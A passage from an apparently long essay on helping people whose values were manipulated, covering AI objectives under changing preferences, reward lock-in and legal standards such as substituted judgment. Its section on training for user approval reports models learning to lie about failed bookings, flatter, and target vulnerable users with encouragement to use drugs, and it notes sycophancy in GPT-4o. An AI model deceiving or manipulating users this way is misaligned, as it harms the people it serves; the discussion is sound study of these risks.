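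Stopping at the first sign of agreement can also make a person seem to have changed. Suppose the prisoner's underlying view stays the same, but his mood varies and he rejects his creed in 20% of conversations. A helper who keeps talking to him until he rejects it has about an 89% chance of hearing a rejection within ten conversations (1 − 0.8¹⁰). A helper who liked the creed would probably stop after the first conversation. To avoid this, helpers could fix the number of conversations in advance and give equal weight to what he says in each.

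### Whether an AI could help without steering

An AI has some advantages as a helper. It can be patient for months, has no friendship to withdraw, and can explain many religions and ways of life in detail. There is also good evidence that conversations with an AI can change people's long-held beliefs.

In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported experiments with 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory and their evidence for it in their own words, and a language model then argued against that evidence over three rounds. Their belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was just as strong two months later. A fact-checker rated 99% of a sample of the model's claims true. In later experiments, the conversations no longer reduced belief when the researchers told the model not to use facts and evidence,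 which suggests that people were responding to reasons and not just to attention or flattery.

This is encouraging for the parts of a creed that concern facts. If the elders have taught the man that everyone who leaves the sect falls ill, an AI could show him what happened to people who left. But Costello and colleagues had given their model a conclusion to argue for, so these conversations don't show how to help someone reflect without steering him. They were legitimate because the evidence against the theories was good, and no such evidence can settle whether the man should love God more than his children.

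In 2026, Costello and colleagues reported that a model using the same technique could increase belief in a conspiracy theory about as much as it could reduce it. Participants rated the model more favourably when it promoted the theory. Telling it to use only accurate information greatly weakened its ability to promote conspiracy theories. This safeguard would protect values less, because a helper could lead the man out of his sect with only true statements, by describing every scandal and leaving out the kindness.

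An assistant could try to avoid this by asking questions, presenting each way of life as its thoughtful followers would, and letting him choose what to discuss. It would still have to decide what to mention first and which of his remarks to follow up on. Since conversations with an AI can leave people less confident in their political views, even a balanced assistant might weaken his faith just by treating it as open to discussion.

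We could measure steering by comparing assistants. Suppose a company of devout believers and a company of atheists each build an assistant for people from sects, following the same rules, and researchers randomly assign people to one or the other. If 30% of the first assistant's users leave their sect and 60% of the second's do, the assistants' own leanings explain the 30-point difference. If the rates are about the same, that is some evidence that the rules prevent steering, though both assistants might share a bias, such as favouring people who explain themselves well.

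No helper, human or artificial, could make the difference exactly zero. Premise 2 is more plausible if it means that a helper can keep its influence small, visible and easy to reverse. The helper could tell the man which topics it had chosen, encourage him to discuss them with people who disagree with it, and leave him alone to think for long periods.

### Better-informed versions of a person

Several philosophers have tried to define what a person should want by imagining an improved version of that person. Restoration lets the real person do the reflecting, but these theories offer a standard for judging how well the restoration has gone.

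In 1979, the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy. People repeatedly confront their desires with the relevant facts, as vividly as possible and at the right moment, while nobody uses praise, rewards or moral language to influence them. Brandt called a desire irrational if it would not survive this. For example, the woman might picture her last overdose each time she felt a craving. The craving is irrational by Brandt's definition if this would eventually make it fade.

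Brandt's test is close to premise 2, because he wanted to test desires using only facts and logic. But it is too lenient on thorough manipulation, because Brandt accepted that a desire counts as rational if no amount of information could weaken it. If the sect trained the man so early and so well that no fact could now weaken his wish to give, the wish passes, though it might have failed if the training had been less effective.

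Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, went further. He proposed that a very powerful AI should be guided by what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. The AI would act only where these improved wishes agree. His proposal concerns humanity as a whole, but he begins with individuals and describes three ways in which predicting their improved wishes can go wrong:

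- Spread: the result is unpredictable, so the same person might end up wanting quite different things.
- Muddle: the person's wishes contradict each other whatever happens.
- Distance: the person's present self would find it hard to understand or accept the result.

If the man did not know that the elders planned to gamble with his savings, a version of him that knew would be only a short distance from his present self, and he would readily agree that he wouldn't want to give them the money once he knew. A version that had studied philosophy for 30 years and become an atheist would be far more distant, and he might not recognise it as himself. Yudkowsky thinks that people helping a friend should not go beyond what the friend would readily agree to, because people predict each other badly and are too fond of interfering for someone's own good. He also thinks an AI should give more weight to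 what distant selves warn against than to what they recommend. This might justify asking the man to delay an irreversible gift, but not sending the money to a cause that his imagined atheist self would prefer.

One part of the proposal, imagining the person as he wishes he were, could make the effects of manipulation worse. The prisoner may wish he were more devoted to his creed, in which case the AI would serve a more fervent version of the person his captors turned him into.

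The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that there is any single improved version of a person. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods and turns most of its readers into egoists. Someone who cares about other people might call it brainwashing before reading it and an eye-opener afterwards. Defining the improved version of this reader as someone with all the information does not determine whether that version has read the novel. The order in which people learn things could also matter. The man might become a priest if he read theology before history, and a sceptic if he read history first.

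If we let each person choose how to be improved, the manipulation may shape the choice. The man may believe that the best way to reflect is to pray with the elders, because the sect taught him that. Asking how he would choose if he were already improved assumes we know what counts as an improvement. Nor would an improved self's approval justify the procedure that produced it, since a brainwashed self would also approve of the procedure that produced it.

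A defender of idealisation can hope that most reasonable procedures lead to similar results, and Carlsmith allows that this may happen for some choices. Nearly every improved version of the woman would object to her stealing from her sister, even if those versions disagreed about whether she should ever take opioids again. Carlsmith suggests that people treat their imagined selves as advisers they can listen to or ignore, and he thinks that people partly create their values by choosing.

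This affects premise 3. If reflection can lead to several conclusions, the man's decision after a year of it does not reveal the values he had all along or would have had without the sect. The decision may still deserve authority because he made it himself, knowing how he came by his faith and able to decide otherwise. We respect other adults' decisions even though they depend on similar accidents. He should also be able to change his mind later, so a helper has reason to keep reversible choices reversible even after he has reflected.

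### Restoring someone against their will

So far the four people have accepted help. But the woman may refuse treatment, and the man may say he does not want to examine his faith. The argument for restoration then seems to support forcing it on them, since their refusal comes from the condition that restoration is meant to cure.

Force is easiest to defend in emergencies. If the woman has overdosed and is unconscious, a doctor should revive her without asking. Force is reasonably defensible when the person faces serious, irreversible harm, cannot understand or weigh the decision, and would probably regain that ability soon. The helper must also use the mildest method that would work and stop when the ability returns, even if the person then makes the choice the helper feared. A helper who would continue until the person chose differently is enforcing a value. Where the ability is unlikely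 to return, doctors and courts need other tests.

Some people with anorexia accept a defence of this kind. Tan, Stewart and colleagues (2010) interviewed patients for *Attitudes of patients with anorexia nervosa to compulsory treatment and coercion* and found that they generally thought compulsory treatment was appropriate when it would save a life. How coerced they felt depended more on whether they trusted the people involved than on how much staff restricted them.

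Harcarik and colleagues argue that nobody should lose the right to decide because of a poor ability to value unless the impairment is substantial and comes from some malfunction of the mind or brain. They fear that without the malfunction requirement, assessors would find incapacity wherever they disapproved of someone's values. They add that forcing treatment on someone who lacks capacity is not necessarily good for them. Under their capacity standard, the woman and the patient might sometimes lose the right to decide, but the man from the sect would not, because he is healthy.

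Compulsion can also destroy the ability to reflect that it is meant to restore. Someone locked in a room with a helper cannot safely disagree, has no real alternative, and may learn to say whatever will get them released. Studies of deprogramming could not separate what people came to believe about their old group from what the deprogrammers had taught them. *Ethical issues related to restrictive practices for anorexia nervosa in young people* lists damage to the patient's relationship with staff, and a possible rise in self-harm and suicide, among the objections to forced treatment. For the woman, enforced abstinence would also lower her tolerance, so her old dose could kill her if she went back to it.

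Wieland offers an alternative for people who have never formed wishes of their own. She imagines a woman who has always deferred to her parents and then to her husband, and who wants a medical procedure because he wants her to have it. We cannot know what she would have wanted in a freer life, and our answer may just describe someone like ourselves. If we ask what similar women want, we hand her decision to them. Wieland concludes that the doctor should respect the woman's request, though this is unsatisfying, while other people work to create conditions in which she could form her own wishes.

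An assistant could treat the man much the same way. It could tell him what it knows about the sect's finances, suggest that he give a tenth now and the rest in a year, and make sure he knows where he could live if he ever left. If he listens to all this and still wants to give everything tomorrow, the assistant can't point to any incapacity and has only its doubts about how he came to want it.

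## Objectives for an AI that serves the person

When the man from the sect asks an assistant to transfer his savings, its response depends on its objective, the quantity its designers built it to maximise. Designers usually assume that a person's values stay fixed. Carroll and colleagues examined eight objectives for cases where values can change and the AI can change them.

### A model in which the AI can change the person

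A Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process extends the Markov decision process, a standard way to model a series of choices. In the standard model, the world is in some state at each step, the AI takes an action that affects the next state, and a fixed reward function scores the step. The extended model adds the person's cognitive state, which covers everything that affects how they evaluate events, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change this state too. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, so the same event can score well under one and badly under another.

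Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single way of behaving is best under every reward function the person could come to have. Bob's situation is normatively ambiguous. He has two cognitive states, natural and influenced, and in each he scores the AI's two options as follows.

| Bob's cognitive state | AI does nothing | AI shows him conspiracy material |
|---|---|---|
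| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | 100 |

Showing Bob the material puts him in the influenced state at the next step, and doing nothing returns him to the natural state. According to his natural values, the AI should never show it to him, but according to his influenced values, it should always do so, even when he doesn't want it.

### Eight objectives

Each objective is a different answer to the question of whose scores count, Bob's natural ones or his influenced ones, and when.

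- **Real-time reward** scores each step by the values the person has at that step. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over a long period come close to this.
- **Final reward** scores everything by the values the person ends up with. Training a language model on people's ratings of its finished answers is similar.
- **Initial reward** scores everything by the values the person had at the start.
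- **Natural shifts reward** scores each step by the values the person would have had by then if the AI had done nothing.
- **Constrained real-time reward** uses the person's values at each step, but allows only behaviour that leaves those values developing as they would have without the AI.
- **Myopic reward** considers only the next step and scores it by the person's present values.
- **Privileged reward** scores everything by one set of values that the designers have chosen as the correct one. Coherent extrapolated volition is an example.
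- **ParetoUD** allows only behaviour that every reward function the person could come to have rates at least as highly as the AI doing nothing. From what remains, the AI picks something that it could not improve under one reward function without making it worse under another.

Suppose Bob starts with his natural values and the AI plans three steps ahead. Under real-time reward, showing him the material every time scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while doing nothing scores 30, so the AI turns him into a conspiracy theorist. Under final reward, the AI does the same even if it plans only one step ahead, because Bob scores that step at 100 once he has seen the material.

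A defender of real-time reward could say that if Bob dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, his score should be much lower than −100. Carroll and colleagues reply that the influenced Bob could then raise his own scores to ensure the change, and each could keep countering the other with more extreme scores forever. Adding their scores also assumes that both Bobs use the same scale, which many philosophers and economists dispute.

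Maximizing real-time reward can even lead an AI to do something the person never wants. In another of the paper's examples, a person in their original state scores inaction at 5 and an influencing action at 0. Once influenced, they score inaction at 25 and the influencing action at 20. They prefer inaction in both states, but the AI influences them because both scores are higher afterwards.

Serving someone's initial values can also change the person. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An AI that maximises his initial reward pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, although he hates the life once he has it. An AI with the natural shifts objective does the same, because without its help Derek would have kept dreaming of being a poet.

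### When the manipulation came first

Suppose someone else has already turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and the AI has no record of his earlier values. In Carroll and colleagues' model, he recovers as soon as the AI does nothing, but the prisoner's creed may last whether or not an assistant acts. Carroll and colleagues do not work through a case of lasting change, so the last column of the table applies their definitions to one.

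| Objective | Bob starts with natural values | Bob starts influenced but would recover without the AI | Bob starts influenced and would stay influenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Shows the material | Shows it | Shows it |
| Final | Shows it | Shows it | Shows it |
| Initial | Does nothing | Shows it | Shows it |
| Natural shifts | Does nothing | Shows it, if the AI makes a new plan at every step | Shows it |
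| Constrained real-time | Does nothing | Does nothing | Shows it |
| Myopic | Does nothing | Shows it | Shows it |
| Privileged | Depends on the chosen values | Depends on the chosen values | Depends on the chosen values |
| ParetoUD | Does nothing | Does nothing | Depends on which values the designers include |

Under the initial-reward objective, the AI keeps showing Bob what he now likes and also acts to keep him liking it. Carroll and colleagues point out that if he regained his natural values and wanted the AI to stop, it would influence him until he was a conspiracy theorist again. They call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob about his values every month might not end it, because an AI that had kept him influenced would get the same answer each time. An assistant that learned the prisoner's values in the week of his release might likewise respond to his first doubts by sending him his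 captors' writings.

Lock-in can also harm people who have not been manipulated. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that learns what its user, Charlie, wants while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot then encourages those patterns, even though he would have come to question them.

The natural shifts objective was meant to avoid lock-in, but "natural" only means "without this AI". If Bob would recover on his own, an AI that planned everything at the outset would show him the material once, to please him while he is influenced, and then stop. An AI that makes a new plan at every step finds him influenced each time and shows him the material again. If the change is lasting, Bob would have the influenced values even without the AI, so the objective counts what his captors did as natural.

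Constrained real-time reward has a similar weakness. If Bob would recover without the AI, showing him the material would interfere with his recovery, so the constraint forbids it. If he would stay influenced anyway, the material no longer changes his values, so the constraint allows it. But the constraint would then forbid helping him recover, because that would change how his values develop.

ParetoUD depends on which reward functions the designers include. Carroll and colleagues include only those the person could come to have. If nothing the AI does could restore Bob's natural values, only his influenced ones count. His situation is then no longer normatively ambiguous, and showing him conspiracy material counts as unambiguously desirable. The model allows the designers to add his lost values, but they would first have to know what those values were.

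If the AI could help Bob recover, both his natural and his influenced values would count. His natural values would veto the conspiracy material and his influenced values would veto the help, so the AI would do nothing and he would stay as he was. Carroll and colleagues accept that ParetoUD is often this cautious, but it allows more when a person's possible selves agree. In their example, Taylor cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. All of Taylor's possible selves think that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the AI may encourage either career.

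Only the privileged objective could reliably make the AI stop serving Bob's influenced values in all three columns, and only if the designers had chosen his natural values as the privileged ones. A learner with no record of his earlier values does not know what those natural values are.

### Two people with the same numbers

Carroll and colleagues doubt that a cleverer formula would solve this. In their example, Diana is lying on her couch, tired and scrolling through bad news. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once exercise has energised her, she scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100. She now wants the AI to nudge her even when she is tired.

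Diana and Bob have the same numbers, and their cognitive states change in the same way. But many people would say that the AI should nudge Diana and should not turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. An objective that depends only on the numbers must treat the two alike. If these judgements are right, any such objective will make the AI behave wrongly towards one of them.

Conspiracy material misleads Bob, but exercise doesn't mislead Diana, and a complete model of their situations would include this difference. Carroll and colleagues accept that the problem arises partly because the model omits it, but they expect any practical model to omit much of what matters. An AI used by millions of people would face countless such choices, about hobbies, political parties and holidays, and nobody could describe every relevant difference in advance.

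The same difficulty arises with the man from the sect. A man who grew up in a loving and open-minded religious family might give the same scores as he does to prayer, generosity and leaving the faith, and might be just as likely to change. To treat the two men differently, an AI would need information about how they grew up and a view about which upbringings are acceptable. Ammann's criterion for legitimate change is one attempt at such a view.

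### Training on users' approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments in which researchers trained a small language model to win users' approval. The model already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave its answers a thumbs up or a thumbs down. After each round, the researchers trained the model further on the answers rated especially well or badly.

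Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When a booking failed, the model learned to say the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip by mentioning the weather. When users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it left out the drawbacks. When users in therapy-like conversations wanted to use drugs, it learned to encourage them.

The therapy experiment is the most relevant to a person whose values somebody has already manipulated. Williams and colleagues made only some users reward harmful encouragement, and described those users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when they were just 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from their background and encourage them, while giving the others sensible advice. An assistant trained this way might tell most people to stay away from opioids but tell the woman that she deserves a dose.

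Mixing ordinary safety training into each round reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, even though the model did better on safety tests. Using a second language model to filter out problematic conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. Because the users were simulated, the experiments show that this kind of training can produce harmful behaviour, but not how often it does so with real people.

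A milder version of the problem soon appeared in ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the chatbot's underlying model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version tried to please users by validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes weakened the influence of the main reward signal.

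OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. This should help people who enjoy flattery for a day and regret it within a month. It would help the prisoner less, because he might stay satisfied for years with an assistant that praised his creed. Long-term satisfaction is also close to the final-reward objective, which rewards an AI for making people easier to satisfy.

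*Who's in Charge?* examined real users' ratings of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Users gave higher ratings than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distorting their beliefs, value judgements or actions. Ratings were also above average where there were signs that Claude had actually distorted users' beliefs about reality, but well below average where there were signs that it had distorted their value judgements or actions.

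The low ratings are mildly encouraging, since they suggest that some people notice when an AI has led them away from their own values. However, users rated whole conversations, and the study could not show how they would have rated a better answer. Someone who has stopped noticing the influence, as the prisoner may have, would not give a low rating because of it.

### What a good assistant would do

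Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think designers should stop treating a person's preferences as the target. They propose that an AI should meet the standards of its role, which the people it affects should negotiate and agree on. The standard for a general assistant is what a good assistant would do. A good assistant would not claim to be certain what someone values, and would help people make hard choices in an informed way without pretending to know which option is best. It would look past immediate requests to the values behind them, let those values grow without manipulating them, and consider other people's interests.

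On this view, the assistant can treat the man from the sect well without knowing what he would have valued outside it. It can tell him where his money would go, as a good assistant would tell anyone. Developers could also use existing methods to train an AI towards this standard, by asking people to judge whether its answers are good assistance, not whether they like them.

However, the people who set the standard may disagree about the cases that matter here. The elders would probably say that a good assistant makes the transfer promptly and keeps its opinions to itself. Former members might say it should at least ask him to wait. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect society to settle such questions collectively. That could produce a fair rule for assistants even if nobody finds out which values are really his.

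### Limits on influence

In a different proposal, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that AI systems will inevitably shape what people want, so designers should control how this happens. They think an AI should try to improve a person's wellbeing, as far as it can estimate it, within five limits.

- **Inner coherence:** the AI should not create too much conflict between the person's immediate wants, goals, identity and deeper values.
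- **Reflective endorsement:** the person should not look back at the end and wish that things had gone differently.
- **Bounded influence:** the AI should not shift the person's preferences too far or too fast, compared with how they would have developed under some baseline.
- **Epistemic integrity:** the AI should not make the factual beliefs behind the person's preferences less accurate.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less sure the AI is of what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

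These limits would have protected the prisoner from his captors, but several hinder his recovery. His creed may be perfectly coherent, so any doubt would make it less so. If he still holds it at the end, he will approve of having kept it.

The limit on total influence also restricts lasting recovery more than a passing change of mind, because Kanwal and Tran add up the difference between the person's preferences and the baseline at every step. Suppose we measure the strength of the prisoner's creed from 0 to 100 once a week, and a conversation lowers it to 80 when it would otherwise have stayed at 90. If the effect wears off after a week, it uses up 10 points of the AI's allowance, but if it lasts a year, it uses up 10 points every week, or 520 in all.

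Kanwal and Tran acknowledge part of this problem. They say that comparing a person with how they would develop without intervention is not enough when addiction, discrimination or violence has already shaped their preferences, and that intervention may then be necessary to preserve their agency. The designers could choose another baseline, such as how the person would develop with a good human tutor, but they would then have to judge which influences are good for the prisoner. Kanwal and Tran leave open the choice of baseline and the size of the limits.

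The limits on false beliefs and lost options are more useful to a learner without a baseline, because neither requires knowing the person's earlier values. An assistant could correct any false claims the elders had made about people who leave, even if it didn't know what the man would otherwise have believed about God.

### Acting on several candidate sets of values

A learner that cannot identify one set of values could keep several and look for actions that do well under all of them. For the woman, these might include what she wants while craving, what she wants on calm days and what she might want after two years without opioids. Keeping an overdose-reversal medicine at home would do well under nearly all of them, so the learner could recommend it without choosing between them.

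When the candidates disagree, the learner could give each a probability and choose the action with the highest expected score. But this assumes that scores under different sets of values share a scale, as adding the two Bobs' scores did. As in Armstrong's models, an unlikely candidate with enormous scores could also outweigh all the others. Giving every candidate a veto avoids comparing scores but often leads to inaction, particularly if the list includes far-fetched candidates. A reasonable compromise is to give a veto only to candidates with some real support, and only over actions that would do serious and lasting harm by their standards.

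Reversible help is attractive because it lets the learner correct its mistakes. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the man would reject the gift after thinking it over, and if so, a 50% chance that he would realize this within a year. If losing the savings would then harm him by 100 units, asking him to wait a year prevents an expected 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 = 10 units of harm. But waiting also harms him if he does value the gift. If that harm is 10 units, the expected harm is 0.8 × 10 = 8 units, so asking him to wait is slightly better. If the elders would shun him for holding back and the harm is 20 units, the expected harm is 16 units, so giving now is better.

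These figures are invented, and the learner would have little evidence for most of them. But they show that waiting is worthwhile only if he is likely to learn something in the meantime. A year among the elders, with nobody else to talk to, might only strengthen the wish the learner was unsure about.

Keeping options open also favours some values over others. The man may want to give everything because he could never take it back, as some people want a marriage or a religious vow to be permanent, and a trial gift would not give him that. An assistant can still suggest one, but if it always preferred choices he could undo, it would favour people who dislike commitment.

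Delay could be the most dangerous choice for the woman. If each month without treatment carried a 1% risk of a fatal overdose, waiting six months to learn more about her values would carry a risk of nearly 6%. Death is irreversible whatever her values are, so a learner designed to keep her options open should help her start treatment now if she is willing. She can stop treatment later, although stopping may be slow and unpleasant.

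## How law and medicine decide without a record of wishes

Judges and doctors often have to decide for patients who cannot decide for themselves and left no record of their wishes. They use two main standards. Under substituted judgment, the decision-maker tries to make the choice the patient would have made. *Is 'substituted judgment' a valid legal concept?* describes the court's role as voicing the patient's own decision. Under the best interests standard, the decision-maker chooses what is good for the patient.

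Under substituted judgment, a woman who once told her daughter never to put her on a ventilator should be kept off one, even if her doctors think it would do her good. Without a record of the patient's wishes, substituted judgment can fail in two ways. The patient may have had a view that nobody now knows, as with the patient who gambles, or may never have been able to form one, which is closer to the case of the man from the sect.

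### Joseph Saikewicz

The leading case is the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Superintendent of Belchertown State School v. Saikewicz* (1977). Joseph Saikewicz was 67 and had lived in state institutions since 1923. He had a profound intellectual disability, communicated by gestures and grunts, and could not tell his carers whether he was in pain. In April 1976, doctors found he had a form of leukaemia that is always fatal.

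Chemotherapy offered him a 30 to 40% chance of remission, which would probably last between 2 and 13 months. It would first make him much sicker, and staff would probably have to restrain him while drugs dripped into a vein for 12 or 24 hours a day. Without it, he would probably die painlessly within weeks or months. Most patients who can choose accept the treatment.

A judge ordered the doctors not to give the treatment, and a higher court agreed. The higher court held that the decision should be the one Saikewicz would make if he were competent, but that in making it, the imagined competent Saikewicz would have to consider that the real one could not understand what was happening to him and never would.

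The court therefore gave little weight to what most patients choose. Those patients know why they are suffering, and hope makes it bearable. The court reasoned that the fair question was whether most people would agree if they knew only that strangers were going to move them, perhaps tie them down, and hurt them for a benefit they could not grasp. This is like matching a comparison group on the traits that matter, except that nobody can survey such a group.

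### The imagined chooser

Critics object that the court imagined a man who could not exist, one who understood leukaemia well enough to weigh months of life against pain but was still bewildered by the drip. Nothing in Saikewicz's 67 years showed how he would have balanced the two.

The court's defenders can reply that competent people may refuse chemotherapy, so always treating people like Saikewicz would give them fewer rights than everyone else. Treatment would also have frightened and confused him, regardless of who imagined what he would choose. This is a good defence of the result, but it relies on what treatment would have done to him rather than on any preference he had. The lawyer whom the judge appointed to represent him had recommended not treating him because that was in his best interests.

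In the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Guardianship of Doe* (1992), the majority admitted that substituted judgment is "a legal fiction" for someone who has never been competent. The case concerned a 33-year-old woman whose disease had destroyed her brain function. The trial judge took her parents' views as the best guide to what she would have wanted, and found that she would choose to stop tube feeding. The majority upheld this decision, arguing that without the fiction she would have no way to exercise her right to refuse treatment.

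Three judges dissented. Justice Nolan thought the woman was at least as likely to hope that others would keep meeting her needs as to want the feeding to end. He added that someone who has never been healthy may value her life more than a healthy person would in her place. Justice O'Connor pointed out that the woman, if competent, might have considered her life a gift from God.

Nolan also traced the doctrine to an English case of 1816, in which a court gave away part of the estate of a man who had lost his reason. Later judges applied the doctrine only to people who had once been of sound mind, and they wanted evidence about the particular person, such as past gifts or affection for the recipient. Under that older rule, a judge could apply the doctrine to the patient who gambles if there were enough evidence, but not to someone like Saikewicz.

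When a court has to imagine what a person would choose, it can also conclude that they would consent to almost anything. *Tipping the Scales (2016)* describes Brandon, a severely disabled young man whose constant vomiting had become life-threatening. A Massachusetts court authorised a device that gave him electric shocks, reasoning that he would have approved if he were competent.

### When the judge admits there is no evidence

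The Committee for Public Counsel Services' *Brief of Respondent-Appellant* (2015) describes a case closer to one in which a person's earlier values are lost. D.E., a nursing home resident with dementia, had no known family, and nobody involved had known him while he was competent. The home wanted permission not to resuscitate him if his heart or breathing stopped. He had once expressed a preference about chest compressions, but the judge gave it no weight because he was already severely impaired when he expressed it.

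The judge wrote that working out D.E.'s own preference would take "a degree of clairvoyance" that the court did not have, and instead assessed D.E.'s best interests objectively. The final order still presented the result as D.E.'s preference. Massachusetts law helps explain why. According to the Committee for Public Counsel Services' *Substituted Judgment and Extraordinary Treatment* (2014), a court there may not approve such treatment merely because it would be good for the patient.

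New York's highest court reached a different result in *Matter of Storar* (1981). A man with a lifelong intellectual disability and terminal cancer needed blood transfusions to keep him from bleeding to death. The judges refused to stop them, because nobody could know what he would have wanted.

Where there is no evidence, the default largely decides the case. In Saikewicz, the court said that judges should order treatment unless they were persuaded that the patient would have refused it. But in Doe, it let judges decide on the balance of probabilities, provided they wrote detailed findings, and rejected a request for the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence. If a learner assigned a 55% probability to the man from the sect having kept his savings, that would be enough on the balance of probabilities but not under the stricter standard, so its designers' choice of standard would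 decide his case.

### England's Mental Capacity Act

England and Wales use a best interests test that includes much of substituted judgment. The official commentary on the *Mental Capacity Act 2005 (2005)* explains that the Act deliberately leaves "best interests" undefined and requires decision-makers to consider all the relevant circumstances. As far as they reasonably can, they must find out:

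- the person's past and present wishes and feelings, especially anything they wrote while they had capacity
- the beliefs and values that would be likely to influence their decision if they had capacity
- anything else they would be likely to consider.

Decision-makers must also consider whether the person is likely to regain capacity, and must help them take part in the decision as fully as possible.

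An English judge could have given some weight to what D.E. said about chest compressions, because present wishes count even when illness has affected them. The judge could also have admitted that there was no evidence of D.E.'s earlier values and decided on other grounds, without presenting the decision as his. But the Act does not rank these considerations, so judges with no record to constrain them may fall back on their own ideas of a good life.

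The Act applies only to people with an impairment of the mind or brain, so it would not cover the man from the sect. The capacity standard that Harcarik and colleagues defend has the same limit.

### Will and preferences

The UN committee that monitors the convention on disability rights rejects the "best interests" standard for adults. In a general comment (United Nations, 2014), it called for decisions to follow the "best interpretation of will and preferences" when substantial efforts have failed to establish what a person wants. Skowron, a legal scholar at York, notes that the committee has said little about what this means, and warns against treating the "best" interpretation as simply the true one.

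That distinction matters when there is no record, because nobody could supply a best interpretation for Saikewicz if it had to be true. His carers could supply one if it only had to be a careful and respectful reading of what he did express, such as his attachment to familiar surroundings and his distress when strangers handled him. But the prisoner expresses his will clearly, and a faithful reading of it would support his creed.

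The committee warns that people who depend on others for support may come under undue influence. It lists fear, aggression, threats, deception and manipulation between the person and their supporter as signs of this. These signs might expose an abusive carer, but they would be harder to find in the case of the prisoner, whose captors are gone, or a sect whose members treat each other kindly.

In June 2026, the UK Supreme Court gave present wishes more legal force when seven judges set aside its 2014 decision in *Cheshire West* (39 Essex Chambers, 2026). They ruled that people who lack the capacity to decide about their care can still consent to arrangements that would otherwise deprive them of their liberty. Hall (2026) writes in *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* that the case arose from a plan in Northern Ireland to let such people consent by expressing their wishes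 and feelings.

Three charities that took part in the case called the ruling "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation", as reported in Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty*. The ruling respects people who are happy where they live but would fail a test of capacity. But a resident may seem content because she has learned that objecting does no good. A learner with no record of a person's earlier values faces the same risk of mistaking resignation for contentment.

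### Undue influence and coercive control

Courts can act against manipulation without deciding what the person would otherwise have valued. The classic English case, Allcard v Skinner (1887), is much like that of the man from the sect. A woman joined a religious sisterhood, took vows of poverty and obedience, and gave it her property. Its rules forbade her to seek outside advice without the permission of the superior, who received the gifts. She left, and about six years later she sued for what remained of the money. Nobody had deceived her, but the Court of Appeal found that she could have recovered it if she had sued sooner.

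When someone makes a large gift to a person or group with great influence over them, English judges may presume that the influence caused the gift. The recipient must then show that the giver decided freely, often by proving that the giver had independent advice. An assistant could likewise suggest that the man see a lawyer whom the elders did not choose. The elders might welcome this, because the gift would be harder to challenge afterwards. The law helps less if the man never complains, since he would normally have to bring the claim himself.

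In DL v A Local Authority (2012), the Court of Appeal confirmed that judges may protect adults who still have capacity but cannot decide freely because of coercion. The case concerned an elderly couple whose son was accused of threatening and controlling them. The main aim of such protection is to give people room to make their own decisions, which is a legal version of restoring reflective capacity.

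Coercive control within families and intimate relationships has also been a crime in England and Wales since 2015. Prosecutors must prove a serious effect on the victim, such as repeated fear of violence or distress that disrupts daily life, and a contented member of a sect would show neither.

### Rawls's fallback

Rawls argues that the less we know about someone's settled aims, the more we should secure "the things he presumably wants whatever else he wants". He calls these primary goods. They include rights, liberties, opportunities, income and the social basis of self-respect, and he counts health as a natural primary good. He reasons that people who did not yet know their own values would want this protection in case they ever became unable to look after themselves.

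The court in Saikewicz cited a version of this idea. If we do not know someone's preferences, we should act on those a reasonable person in their situation would have. If they ever became competent, they could then agree that we had treated them fairly, even if we had guessed their preferences wrong.

The rule works well for the woman during an overdose, because she has to survive to pursue anything she values, whether that is sobriety, her sister or the drug. The rule also supports finding the prisoner somewhere safe to live before anyone discusses his creed.

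It is less neutral for the man from the sect. Outsiders would want to protect his health, his safety and his means to leave. If his faith forbids a certain medicine, he may think that accepting it would endanger his soul. He may see keeping money for an escape as disloyal, and he wants to give away savings that Rawls's list counts as good for him. The philosopher Thomas Nagel objected in 1973 that primary goods are more useful for individual plans than for lives that depend on a shared community.

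Rawls could answer that nobody has to use these goods. The man can have a legal right to leave and still stay for life, or own his savings and then give them away. This reply is strong for rights, but weaker when an assistant holds back his money to protect his opportunities, because he then cannot do what he wants with it.

When Rawls ruled out forced conversion, he held that others may decide for a person only if that person's reason has evidently failed. The same limit applies here. The man runs his own life and can explain his faith, so the rule gives others no authority to override him, though it can still guide what they offer him.

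### Dementia, where there is a record

When someone has dementia, their family often knows what they used to value, and the dispute is about whether those values still count. Franklin-Hall (2024), in *Remaining True to Ourselves*, imagines Ms Bell, who once cared deeply about keeping heirlooms in the family. Now she happily gives them to neighbours, and jokes when her daughter reminds her of her old wishes.

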